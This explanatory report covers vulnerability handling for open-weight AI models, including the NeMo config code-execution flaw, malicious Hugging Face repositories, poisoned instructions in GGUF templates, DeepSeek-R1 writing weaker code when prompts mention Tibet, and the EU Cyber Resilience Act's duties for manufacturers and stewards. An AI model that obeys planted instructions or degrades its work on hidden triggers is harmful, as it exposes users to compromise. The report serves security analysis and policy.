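# Vulnerability handling duties for releasers of open-weight AI models

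## Open-weight releases and how software vulnerabilities are reported and fixed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI, universities and many individuals have published models this way. People often call these models open source. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but no one can undo the release.

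Vulnerability handling means taking in reports of security problems in a product that people already use, repairing the product, and telling its users. Software makers have established practices for this, and regulators have begun to write those practices into law. The releaser of a model, meaning whoever first publishes its weights, has far less guidance, and software is the obvious place to look for it.

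In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks warned NVIDIA of a serious vulnerability in NeMo, NVIDIA's library of reusable code for building and loading AI models. A NeMo model file contains the weights and a short settings file. When loading a model, NeMo passed these settings unchecked to a function in another library, Hydra, and the function would run any Python command they specified. An attacker could therefore take a popular model, add a line to its settings, upload the result as an improved version, and run code on the computer of anyone who loaded it. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, found that the vulnerability dated back to at least 2020 and counted more than 700 models in the NeMo format on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Libraries from Salesforce and from a joint team at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL had the same vulnerability.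 Models that use the three libraries had been downloaded tens of millions of times in total.

NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, registered it as CVE-2025-23304 with a severity of High, and released NeMo 2.3.2, which checks what each command refers to before running it. The Apple and EPFL researchers corrected their code in June 2025, and Salesforce followed on 31 July. Unit 42 published its account only after these fixes, and as of December 2025 it had found no attacks that used the vulnerability. No model weights had to change, because the fault was in ordinary code around the models, which its owners could rewrite.

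The flaw described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is harder to locate. CrowdStrike, another security company, tested the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19% of the model's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the grading, with 91% accuracy against a human on a sample of 85 answers. The behaviour arises somewhere in the model's 671 billion parameters rather than in a line of code, and CrowdStrike could only guess at how training had produced it. Its immediate advice was that companies using such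 models should test them thoroughly in the setting where they will be deployed.

### What a release contains

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its report on open models that they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights do nothing on their own. A configuration file, usually config.json, gives the software the network's dimensions so it can put each weight in its place. A tokenizer splits text into the fragments, or tokens, that the model processes, and turns the model's output back into text. Many releases also include a chat template, which lays out a conversation in the format used in training. GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own machine, can store templates and system instructions in the same file as the weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* resulted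 from a search of such files for poisoned instructions.

If a model has an unusual design, the releaser may add loading code, which runs on the user's machine once the user agrees to trust it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) treat that agreement as a critical security concern in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, because the user is agreeing to run a stranger's program. The remaining parts of the release are documents for people to read. A model card describes the model's purpose and test results, and a licence sets the terms of use, which NTIA warns can be hard to enforce.

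Older model files rely on pickle, a Python module that executes code whenever it opens a file. Hugging Face's newer safetensors format stores only weights and a little descriptive data, so opening a safetensors file does not execute code. Salesforce's library used safetensors exclusively but was still open to attack through config.json.

### Who controls what

The releaser decides what goes into the release, can publish a corrected version, and can post a warning on the model's page. It has little power beyond that. According to NTIA, developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with them, and they cannot withdraw access.

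A host, the platform that stores and distributes the files, can delete them, scan them or attach warnings. In May 2026 Hugging Face took down a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a near-verbatim copy of its model card, and included a script that downloaded data-stealing malware. The repository's download counter had passed 200,000 by then, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), though the counter doesn't reliably show how many people ran the script. A host also can't delete copies stored elsewhere. When Hugging Face disabled five malicious models in November 2026, one copy stayed available on another platform, Ollama, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Developers can also release a model without a host, as the French company Mistral AI did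 when it distributed Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, the library that most people use to load models. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that a model's configuration file could make Transformers run an attacker's code with no warning or prompt, even with the recommended safety setting switched on. SC Media put downloads of the vulnerable versions at an estimated 232 million over six months. Because the flaw was in the library, releasers of sound models had not caused it and could not fix it.

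People also make derivatives of released models. They train a model further, compress it, prune it or merge it with others, then publish the result as their own file in their own repository, where the original releaser cannot change it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that one small sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads, 24 models fine-tuned from it and 82 public applications running it, despite a public flag that its file format could execute code. Some of the 24 fine-tuned models had inherited the format.

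Deployers build a model into a product or service. They choose the version, decide which data and tools the model can reach, and can add filters or switch to another model. Users control little beyond what they type. Someone who runs a model at home is also a deployer, but usually has no security team.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

The terms flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability overlap, and different professions use them differently. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve AI reporting systems in order to design a common one, *FLARE-AI*. They use flaw as the broadest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability share the same core definition, a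 set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the word hazard and security professionals use vulnerability.

In security work, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm or get past a protection. The NeMo hole fits this definition because an attacker could use it at will, although it led to no known incident. DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write weaker code for Tibetan customers is a flaw, and a hazard for anyone who ships that code. It becomes a vulnerability in the strict sense if an outsider can slip the trigger words into a prompt or count on their being there. The distinction matters because a security team may turn away a report that does not describe a vulnerability.

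### From private report to public advisory

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) sketches the history of how software vulnerabilities are disclosed. The paper studies an EU law that, among much else, sets lighter duties for the stewards of open-source software. In direct disclosure, the person who found a vulnerability dealt with the vendor privately, and sometimes nobody else ever learned of it. Full disclosure was partly a reaction to vendors who would not cooperate. The finder published everything, possibly without any notice, which exposed users before a patch existed. Most of the industry now follows a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the vulnerability privately, often with an intermediary's help, and the vendor gets a fixed time to produce a fix before the information is published.

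The finder first writes to the vendor with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and the vendor acknowledges the report. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the vendor has not answered after 15 days, down from 30. The vendor then triages the report by reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a vulnerability, and ranking it against everything else in the queue. Engineers then write a fix and test it. Both sides agree to keep the details confidential throughout this time, an arrangement called an embargo.

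The process ends with an advisory, a public notice of what is wrong, which versions it affects and what users should do. The advisory normally carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE corporation runs. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds its own entry for each. A shared number identifies the same bug across different organisations, scanning tools and news reports. Some vendors release patches without an advisory, which leaves users with no particular reason to install them quickly.

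Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and what it publishes about them. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, from verifying a report to releasing the remedy. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

When a vendor does not answer, or when one flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator can step in. In Europe, national computer security incident response teams do this. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, whose staff wrote the field's standard handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In a recent case, again involving Transformers, the library wrote files from an untrusted model repository to disk even when the user declined to trust them. CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026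 and published a note on 1 September, with a CVE number and no statement from the company. In one version of the note, Kemerer (2026) told users that no patch was available and how to protect themselves in the meantime; in another, Kemerer gives release 5.17.0 as the fix.

Finders and coordinators set most deadlines, to stop vendors from leaving reports unaddressed. The most common deadline became 90 days. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, used it before Google (2015) extended it to the whole company. Yahoo also allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allowed 120. CERT/CC has long been stricter. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, though it allows exceptions.

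The 90-day norm is weakening. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, set out a timetable for cutting Project Zero's deadline to 30 days and ended the extra 30 days it had given users to install a fix.

| Who reports | Days from report to publication, December 2026 | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | None announced |
| Project Zero (Silvanovich) | 90 | 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
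| Anthropic | 90 | From 1 January 2027: 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |

AI is the reason in both cases. Language models find bugs so quickly that someone else, possibly an attacker, may well find the same bug during the embargo, which protects users only while the bug stays secret. They also help attackers use a patch to identify the flaw it fixes, enough that Silvanovich treats the time between a patch and an attack as roughly zero. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical specification, and agrees a separate timeline with the vendor. Neither policy covers flaws in model weights.

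### What disclosure takes for granted

The system for reporting and fixing software vulnerabilities assumes that a product has a known maintainer, that the maintainer can write a fix, and that users will install it. With software, these assumptions hold often enough for the system to work, but each is in doubt for published weights.

An open-weight model may have no clear maintainer to receive a vulnerability report. Palo Alto Networks knew whom to write to at NVIDIA, but a popular derivative may come from an account with a nickname and no contact address. A merged model is built from several others, none of whose makers agreed to maintain it. Unit 42 observes that new variants of leading models often come from people with no tie to any reputable institution. Even a large company may not consider itself still responsible for maintaining a model it released last year.

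Flaws in model weights are also harder to fix than flaws in code. The NeMo engineers could find the faulty call, add a check before it and confirm that the attack no longer worked. Nobody can open DeepSeek-R1's weights file and correct the part that makes it write less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet. A releaser can train the model further and publish a new version, but would then have to test how that version behaves. One new version would not be enough, because CrowdStrike found the same problem in the smaller model.

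A fix helps only those who install it. The developer of a closed model updates the copy on its own servers, and every user has the new version at once. Developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem, because a fix to a shared component has to be added to every product that contains it. Willis (2025) tried to shorten that delay at Project Zero by announcing, within about a week of each vulnerability report, which vendor's product it concerned.

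Nguyen and colleagues provide the best figures on downstream use. They searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 deployed applications. The recurring code patterns they extracted showed no sign that developers checked a model's origin or cleaned it before use. A mention in public code does not prove that anyone runs the model, and some mentions may predate the warning. Still, thousands of projects referenced these models, even though the dangers were mostly of a familiar kind, in files that a scanner could recognise and a public database had listed.

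## The EU's lighter duties for open-source software stewards

Open-source software poses a similar problem, because a component that thousands of products contain may come from volunteers who earn nothing from it and do not know who uses it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) divides responsibility largely according to who makes money. A company that sells a product must handle the vulnerabilities in all of it, including the parts it took from others for free. An organisation that keeps an open-source project going without selling it is an open-source software steward and has much lighter duties. An individual who publishes code and earns nothing from it has no duties. Lawmakers wrote these rules for code, and it is uncertain whether they cover model weights, but few laws go into as much detail about the duties of people who give software away.

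### The dispute over "commercial activity"

The European Commission's September 2022 proposal for the Act put duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and had no separate role for open-source organisations. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, excluded open-source software that people develop or supply outside a "commercial activity". Besides selling the software, commercial activity could include charging for technical support or running a platform that made money from other services. A foundation that gave its software away and sold support for it might therefore have become a manufacturer, with the same duties as a company that makes routers.

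Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, identifies this phrase as the sticking point. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and other groups protested in an open letter. The Python Software Foundation, which distributes Python for free, feared it could be liable for any product containing Python code. Critics warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry, according to Kelly's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*, and before a European Parliament vote that July, open-source advocates called the law a "death knell" for open-source development in Europe. The EU held its position throughout, and some in the community suspected lawmakers of deliberately ignoring their objections.

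The objectors wanted the duties to fall on companies that sell products, because those companies have the revenue and know how they use the code. Recital 19 of the final text shows why lawmakers were concerned. Many open-source products matter to cybersecurity even though nobody sells them, and a complete exemption would have left no organisation accountable for them.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a compromise on 30 November 2023 that included the steward role. The Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024 and the Council on 10 October, and the Act entered into force on 10 December.

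The open-source community got most of what it had asked for. Under the Act, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer earns no money from it, regardless of who paid for its development. Companies can fund a project, contribute code to it and rely on its regular releases without making it commercial. A non-profit can earn money as long as everything left after costs goes to its non-profit aims, and it can accept donations if it does not intend to make a profit. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to a project that is not their responsibility.

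The EU reserves its full rules for manufacturers, including businesses that make money from open-source products. These businesses get one concession. If their product belongs to a category the Act treats as important, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems, they can assess its conformity themselves, provided they publish the technical documentation. Makers of closed products in these categories may need an outside assessor.

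### What a manufacturer must do

A manufacturer develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. It must assess the product's security risks before the product goes on the market, and it must not supply a product that has known exploitable vulnerabilities.

Part II of Annex I then turns much of the established practice of vulnerability handling into law. The manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the product's components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and send out security updates free of charge with an advisory. Where technically feasible, security updates must come separately from new features, so that users can install a fix without them. The manufacturer also needs a policy on coordinated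 vulnerability disclosure and a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities.

Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish the details of the vulnerability, including its severity. It may delay publishing until users have had a chance to install the patch, but only if it thinks the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits. The duty to handle vulnerabilities normally lasts at least five years. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. The manufacturer must also give users a single point of contact that is not fully automated.

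These duties cover the whole product, including open-source components that the manufacturer did not write. The manufacturer must take care when choosing them. Recital 34 suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, searching for it in public vulnerability databases, or running extra tests. If the manufacturer later finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must also share that with the maintainer.

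The main justification for asking so little of stewards is that when an open-source project does not repair a flaw, a company with revenue further down the chain still has to. This does not protect people who take the component directly from the project, with no manufacturer in between, such as anyone who downloads a model to run at home.

### What a steward must do

The English text defines a steward as a legal person, "other than a manufacturer", that gives sustained and systematic support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. An individual therefore cannot be a steward. Foundations fit the definition most easily, but companies can fit it too, because recital 19 also mentions organisations that develop and publish open-source software in a business context.

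Article 24 of the Act requires the steward to put in place a cybersecurity policy and document it in a way that others can verify. The policy must encourage the project's developers to build secure software, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily. It must also cover how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities, and encourage open-source developers to share information about them. It may take account of the steward's legal and organisational situation.

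Article 24 requires the steward to have a policy that will "foster" effective vulnerability handling by developers. Foundations often cannot order volunteers to write a patch, and the Act does not require the steward to write one itself. A known vulnerability could probably stay open for months without a breach of Article 24, as long as the steward had a genuine policy and the developers had just not got round to fixing it.

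A steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, when they ask for help reducing a risk. These authorities can demand to see the steward's policy. The steward must report some exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

| Matter | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security before release | Risk assessment; no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Policy that encourages secure development |
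| Fixing vulnerabilities | Fix without delay; free security updates | Policy that covers how developers document and fix them |
| Receiving reports | Disclosure policy, contact address, single point of contact | No specific channel required |
| Publishing advisories | Required once a fix is available | Policy that promotes sharing among open-source developers |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation | Must notify, to the extent that it is involved in development |
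| Severe incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a further month | Must notify if the incident affects systems it provides for development |
| Telling users | About exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | About severe incidents that affect those systems |
| Support period | Normally at least five years | None |
| CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity | Required | Not allowed |
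| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Start | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | 11 December 2027 |

A steward's reporting duties depend on its role in the project. A foundation that employs engineers on a project is involved in its development, so it must notify the authorities if it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the software. One that only holds the trademark and signs contracts may not have to. If someone breaks into a server that a foundation provides for building the software, the foundation must report the break-in and warn users. Read literally, though, Article 24 does not require a steward to tell users about an exploited vulnerability in the code itself, which a manufacturer must always do.

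### The reporting clock

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who demonstrates an attack on their own machine does not trigger the reporting deadline. A severe incident can trigger it even if nobody has identified a vulnerability, as Fermigier points out. One example is someone running malicious code in the product or on its users' systems.

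The manufacturer then has 24 hours to send an early warning. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the exploit or incident, it must describe the product, the general nature of the problem, and what the manufacturer and users can do about it. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The Act sets no other deadline for this report, so it never falls due if nobody can fix or mitigate the flaw, although the authorities can ask for an interim report. The final report on a severe incident is due within one month of the 72-hour notification.

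Reports go through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, each report is addressed to a national computer security incident response team and normally reaches ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The team can delay this in exceptional circumstances, such as during a coordinated disclosure, and the Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. An early warning therefore does not have to end an embargo, but the manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it does not do so in time, the national team may inform them itself.

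The time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, the manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the reporting platform does not record when this happens, so manufacturers have to keep their own evidence. The platform opened on 11 September without an interface for automated submissions. According to Fermigier, staff type each report into about twenty text fields and cannot attach files.

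The time limit for reporting also applies to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary of the guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Fermigier adds that a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a component only if its product includes the vulnerable code and that code is reachable in the product.

Under Article 15, anyone else, including developers, users and researchers, may voluntarily notify a national team or ENISA of any vulnerability, exploited or not, and of incidents and near misses. The team may deal with compulsory reports first. It must keep the information confidential, and if an outsider reports an actively exploited vulnerability, it must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for the sender. Without this protection, developers of small projects might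 stay silent for fear of taking on a manufacturer's duties.

### When stewards must start reporting

Stewards' reporting duty begins on 11 December 2027, not 11 September 2026. Article 71 of the Act sets the December 2027 date for the whole law, with two exceptions. Article 14, on reporting by manufacturers, has applied since September 2026, and the chapter on the bodies that assess conformity has applied since June 2026. Stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 24 has no early start date.

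Recital 126 does not bring stewards' reporting duties forward to September 2026. It gives that date for the start of the reporting obligations without limiting them to manufacturers, but a recital cannot override a clear article, though it can help to interpret an unclear one. A better argument for the earlier date is that Article 71 cannot be a complete list of the provisions that apply early, because it omits the definitions in Article 3 and the reporting platform in Article 16, and Article 14 cannot work without them. Article 14 does work for manufacturers without Article 24, however, so even a generous reading of the list gives no reason to include stewards.

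*Art. 24 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the provision, also gives 11 December 2027, and the European Commission mentions only manufacturers on its reporting page. Until then, stewards can use Article 15's principle of voluntary reporting as a model for their policies.

The deadlines stewards will face from December 2027 are less clear. Article 24(3) refers to the paragraphs of Article 14 that create the duties to notify authorities and inform users, but not to paragraphs 2 and 4, which contain the 24-hour and 72-hour limits. A regulator could argue that those two paragraphs only explain how to make the notification, so they apply automatically. A steward could reply that lawmakers listed the paragraphs individually and left these out. A court may never need to decide, since stewards cannot be fined for a late report.

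### Exemptions from fines

Manufacturers that breach Annex I, Article 13 or Article 14 risk the highest fines in the Act. Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement. It exempts micro and small manufacturers (broadly, those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets) only from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. They can still be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline.

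The exemption did not work as first published, because it covered the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64, while the fines for breaking the reporting rules are in paragraph 2. Small manufacturers would have gained nothing, and a steward that failed to report an exploited vulnerability could arguably have faced the top fine. In June 2025 the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the range to paragraphs 2 to 9 in every language. It treated the original range as an obvious error, which is plausible, since recital 120 had described the exemption correctly from the start. Copies of the original text still show the old wording.

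Under Recital 120, member states should also not replace the fines with other financial penalties for the same organisations. An authority can then only order a steward to take corrective action, which Article 52 requires it to do when it finds the steward in breach of Article 24. Article 64 has no early start date, so on a strict reading no manufacturer can face a fine under the Act before December 2027 either, even though manufacturers must already report.

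### Who counts as responsible for a project

The Act leaves several practical questions about open-source projects unanswered, and Article 26 required the Commission to publish guidance on them. The Commission did so in Communication C(2026) 5252 of 27 July 2026, which has more than 80 pages and, by cyberresilienceact.eu's count, 67 practical examples. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow the guidance, and Jones Day notes that they are expected to use it to interpret the Act consistently.

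The Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 linked responsibility for an open-source project to whoever publishes and controls it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Technical permission to change the code was not enough on its own, so a volunteer who can approve changes to a library would not become its manufacturer by approving them. This agrees with the Act's own exemption for contributors. Fermigier finds that the final guidance also spares individual contributors and projects that earn no money.

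Whether free software counts as placed on the market also depends on how its supplier makes money. According to a summary of the draft by Sorena, a compliance company, software that people can freely download and install is not on the market just because they can buy support or advice separately. If customers can get a particular edition only through a paid contract that includes support or better performance, the supplier is making money from that edition and has placed it on the market. Software intended as a component counts as on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it, however many other companies build it into products they sell.

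Many open-source businesses publish a free community edition and sell an enhanced one to companies. The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper* lists dual roles and a project-by-project test among the points that the draft guidance clarified. Fermigier reports that, in the final guidance, the Commission accepts that a company can be the manufacturer of the edition it sells and the steward of the community edition of the same software.

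A company might publish a free database and sell a faster version. It must provide fixes, advisories and support for the paid version, but needs only a policy and limited reporting for the free one. In practice the difference may be small, because the two editions usually share most of their code. When attackers exploit a flaw in the shared code, the company must report it within 24 hours as a manufacturer. It must also fix the flaw for its paying customers, and would have little reason to withhold the fix from everyone else. The lighter role saves the company more work where the free edition contains code that the paid one doesn't, or is an old version that no customer still uses.

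Some companies are unsure whether they might be stewards without intending it. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wanted the Commission to confirm that an organisation giving only incidental support to open-source software is not a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists this among the group's concerns that the Commission did not resolve.

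A company that lends a project server space might wonder whether it counts as a steward, because Recital 19 lists hosting source code and managing a collaboration platform as examples of sustained support. Under Recital 20, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself place it on the market, but this only partly helps the company, because a steward's software need not be on the market. The rest of the definition protects the company better. A steward must systematically support specific products and ensure that they remain viable, and a company that the project could easily replace would struggle to meet that description. It is less clear whether a company that provides a project's only build servers would meet it, and the Commission has left that question open.

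### "A manufacturer" or "the manufacturer"

The permission to hold both roles has a weak legal basis. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", but the French text says "autre que le fabricant" (other than the manufacturer). Fermigier argues that the English wording prevents a company that manufactures any product from being a steward at all, while the French wording only prevents it from being both manufacturer and steward of the same product.

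All 24 language versions of an EU law are equally valid. Fermigier concludes that the guidance goes further than either of these two, because it allows both roles for two editions of the same software. He writes that the companies concerned will welcome this, but that they are relying on a document the Commission can revise.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the community edition and the paid edition are separate products, the French text permits what the guidance permits. The Act does not settle when two editions of one program count as one product, and the answer could depend on how much they differ. The strict English reading is also hard to reconcile with recital 19, which includes among stewards some organisations that develop and publish open-source software in a business context, many of which sell something. When language versions conflict, the Court of Justice looks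 at the purpose and structure of the law, and here both support the guidance. Still, no court has ruled on the question, so a company that relies on the dual role is taking a risk.

EU lawyers have corrected the French text twice without changing the definition of a steward. In June 2025 the Council of the European Union changed "on" to "before" in a sentence applying the reporting duties to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) replaced "quality management systems" with "network management systems" in a list of important products. Either nobody raised the steward definition, or the lawyers did not consider it an error obvious enough to fix with a correction.

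### What is still unfinished

No harmonised standards for the Act are available yet. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows one can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. cyberresilienceact.eu reported no such reference at the end of July 2026, and Fermigier found none in mid-September. Public review of standards for particular product types started in August, and the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* timeline gives 30 October 2027 as the date for further standards, which would leave manufacturers six weeks before the full rules apply.

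Stewards do not need the presumption, because they don't have to meet the requirements in Annex I. The delay still affects them through the manufacturers that use their software. A manufacturer has no agreed standard for checking whether an open-source component is good enough, so it may send the project its own questionnaire, and a popular project could receive hundreds.

Security attestation should reduce that burden. Article 25 of the Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which someone assesses an open-source product against some or all of the Act's requirements, and manufacturers can then rely on the result. The developers need not start or pay for the assessment, since a public administration or a company that uses the component could do so. According to Fermigier, no such programme existed in September 2026.

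Fermigier also considers the question of who pays maintainers unresolved. Manufacturers must send their fixes back to the projects whose code they use, which saves volunteers some work. But a maintainer still has to read each fix, test it and release a new version, and the Act does not require the companies that benefit to pay for that time.

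## What the law already asks of open-weight releasers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers at least some AI products. Its Article 12 explains how the high-risk AI systems it covers can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A company that builds a model into an app and sells the app under its own name is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to *AI in every product*, a note by the law firm CMS, it makes little legal difference whether the company downloads an open model or pays for access to a closed one. CMS also expects that the company will in practice have to list its models in its inventory of components.

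The Act does not mention model weights published on their own, so a releaser's duties under it depend on definitions written for software. Whether those definitions cover weights already matters, because manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

### Are weights "computer code"?

Article 3(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the parts of a system made of "computer code", but the Act does not define computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* explains that the term can generally mean either machine code or source code. Machine code is the binary instructions that a processor executes directly. People write source code in a programming language, and a computer must compile or interpret it.

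Weights are neither, because the processor doesn't follow them as instructions. A program such as Transformers reads them from a file and uses them as data in calculations on the user's prompt. On this reading, publishing a bare safetensors file is like publishing a table of figures. Recital 17 slightly supports this reading, since it refers to "software and data" that people share openly, as if the two were different things.

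Some lawyers read the definition more broadly. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations*, an article about open-source software in general, takes it to include any code that lets someone give a computer orders. Whether weights do this is debatable, but they determine a model's behaviour far more than the code around them does. Weights also cannot fall outside the Act merely because they need another program to run, since the Commission's draft treats uncompiled source code in a text file as software, even though it does nothing on its own.

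Most releases also contain more than weights. Custom loading code is software under any reading of the law. The draft guidance treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product because the printer cannot work without them. A regulator could make the same argument about weights and their loading code. The comparison is imperfect because that passage is about hardware and many models load with a general library that the releaser did not write.

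The European Commission has put off guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act. The January 2026 version of its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains how the Act interacts with nine other sets of EU rules, but not with the AI Act. The final guidance of July 2026 mentions the overlap and says further guidance may address it, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For now, the narrow reading fits the wording better for a bare weights file, but a release that includes its own loading code is at least partly software.

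Even if weights are software, some of their flaws may not be vulnerabilities under the Act. Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm network and information systems, their users or other persons. A hidden instruction on a web page that makes a model leak someone's files is clearly a cyber threat. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison may not be one because it damages no computer system, though one could argue that harm to "other persons" is enough.

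### What counts as a model's source code

The steward role and the exemption for software that earns no money apply only to free and open-source software. To qualify under the Act, the source code must be openly shared, and the licence must grant all the rights that make the software free to access, use, modify and redistribute.

It is unclear what counts as a model's source code. A compiler turns source code into a program, and training turns data into weights, so a model's source is arguably its training code and data. Most open-weight releases would then fail the test. However, the Commission's draft requires source code because people cannot realistically modify or reuse software without it, and people routinely fine-tune and merge models using only the weights. By that reasoning, the weights are close enough to source code.

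The practical argument is weaker for vulnerability handling than for ordinary reuse. Someone who has only the weights can change a model's behaviour, but cannot search for the training documents that introduced a backdoor or retrain the model without them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights. It lists several open questions, including whether publishing weights is enough and what a right to modify means for a system that is too expensive to retrain.

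How a releaser distributes the weights could also matter. Under the draft guidance, "openly shared" code must be publicly available, and the supplier may not restrict it to a limited group or attach conditions to access. Some releasers on Hugging Face make people request access and wait for approval. A model released this way might not qualify, even with a standard open-source licence.

If weights are not software, a releaser of bare weights therefore has no duties under the Act. If they are software but not open source, nobody can be their steward, and a releaser that supplies them in the course of business is a manufacturer. If they are open-source software, the releaser may be a steward, and becomes a manufacturer only if it makes money from them.

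### Licences that forbid some uses

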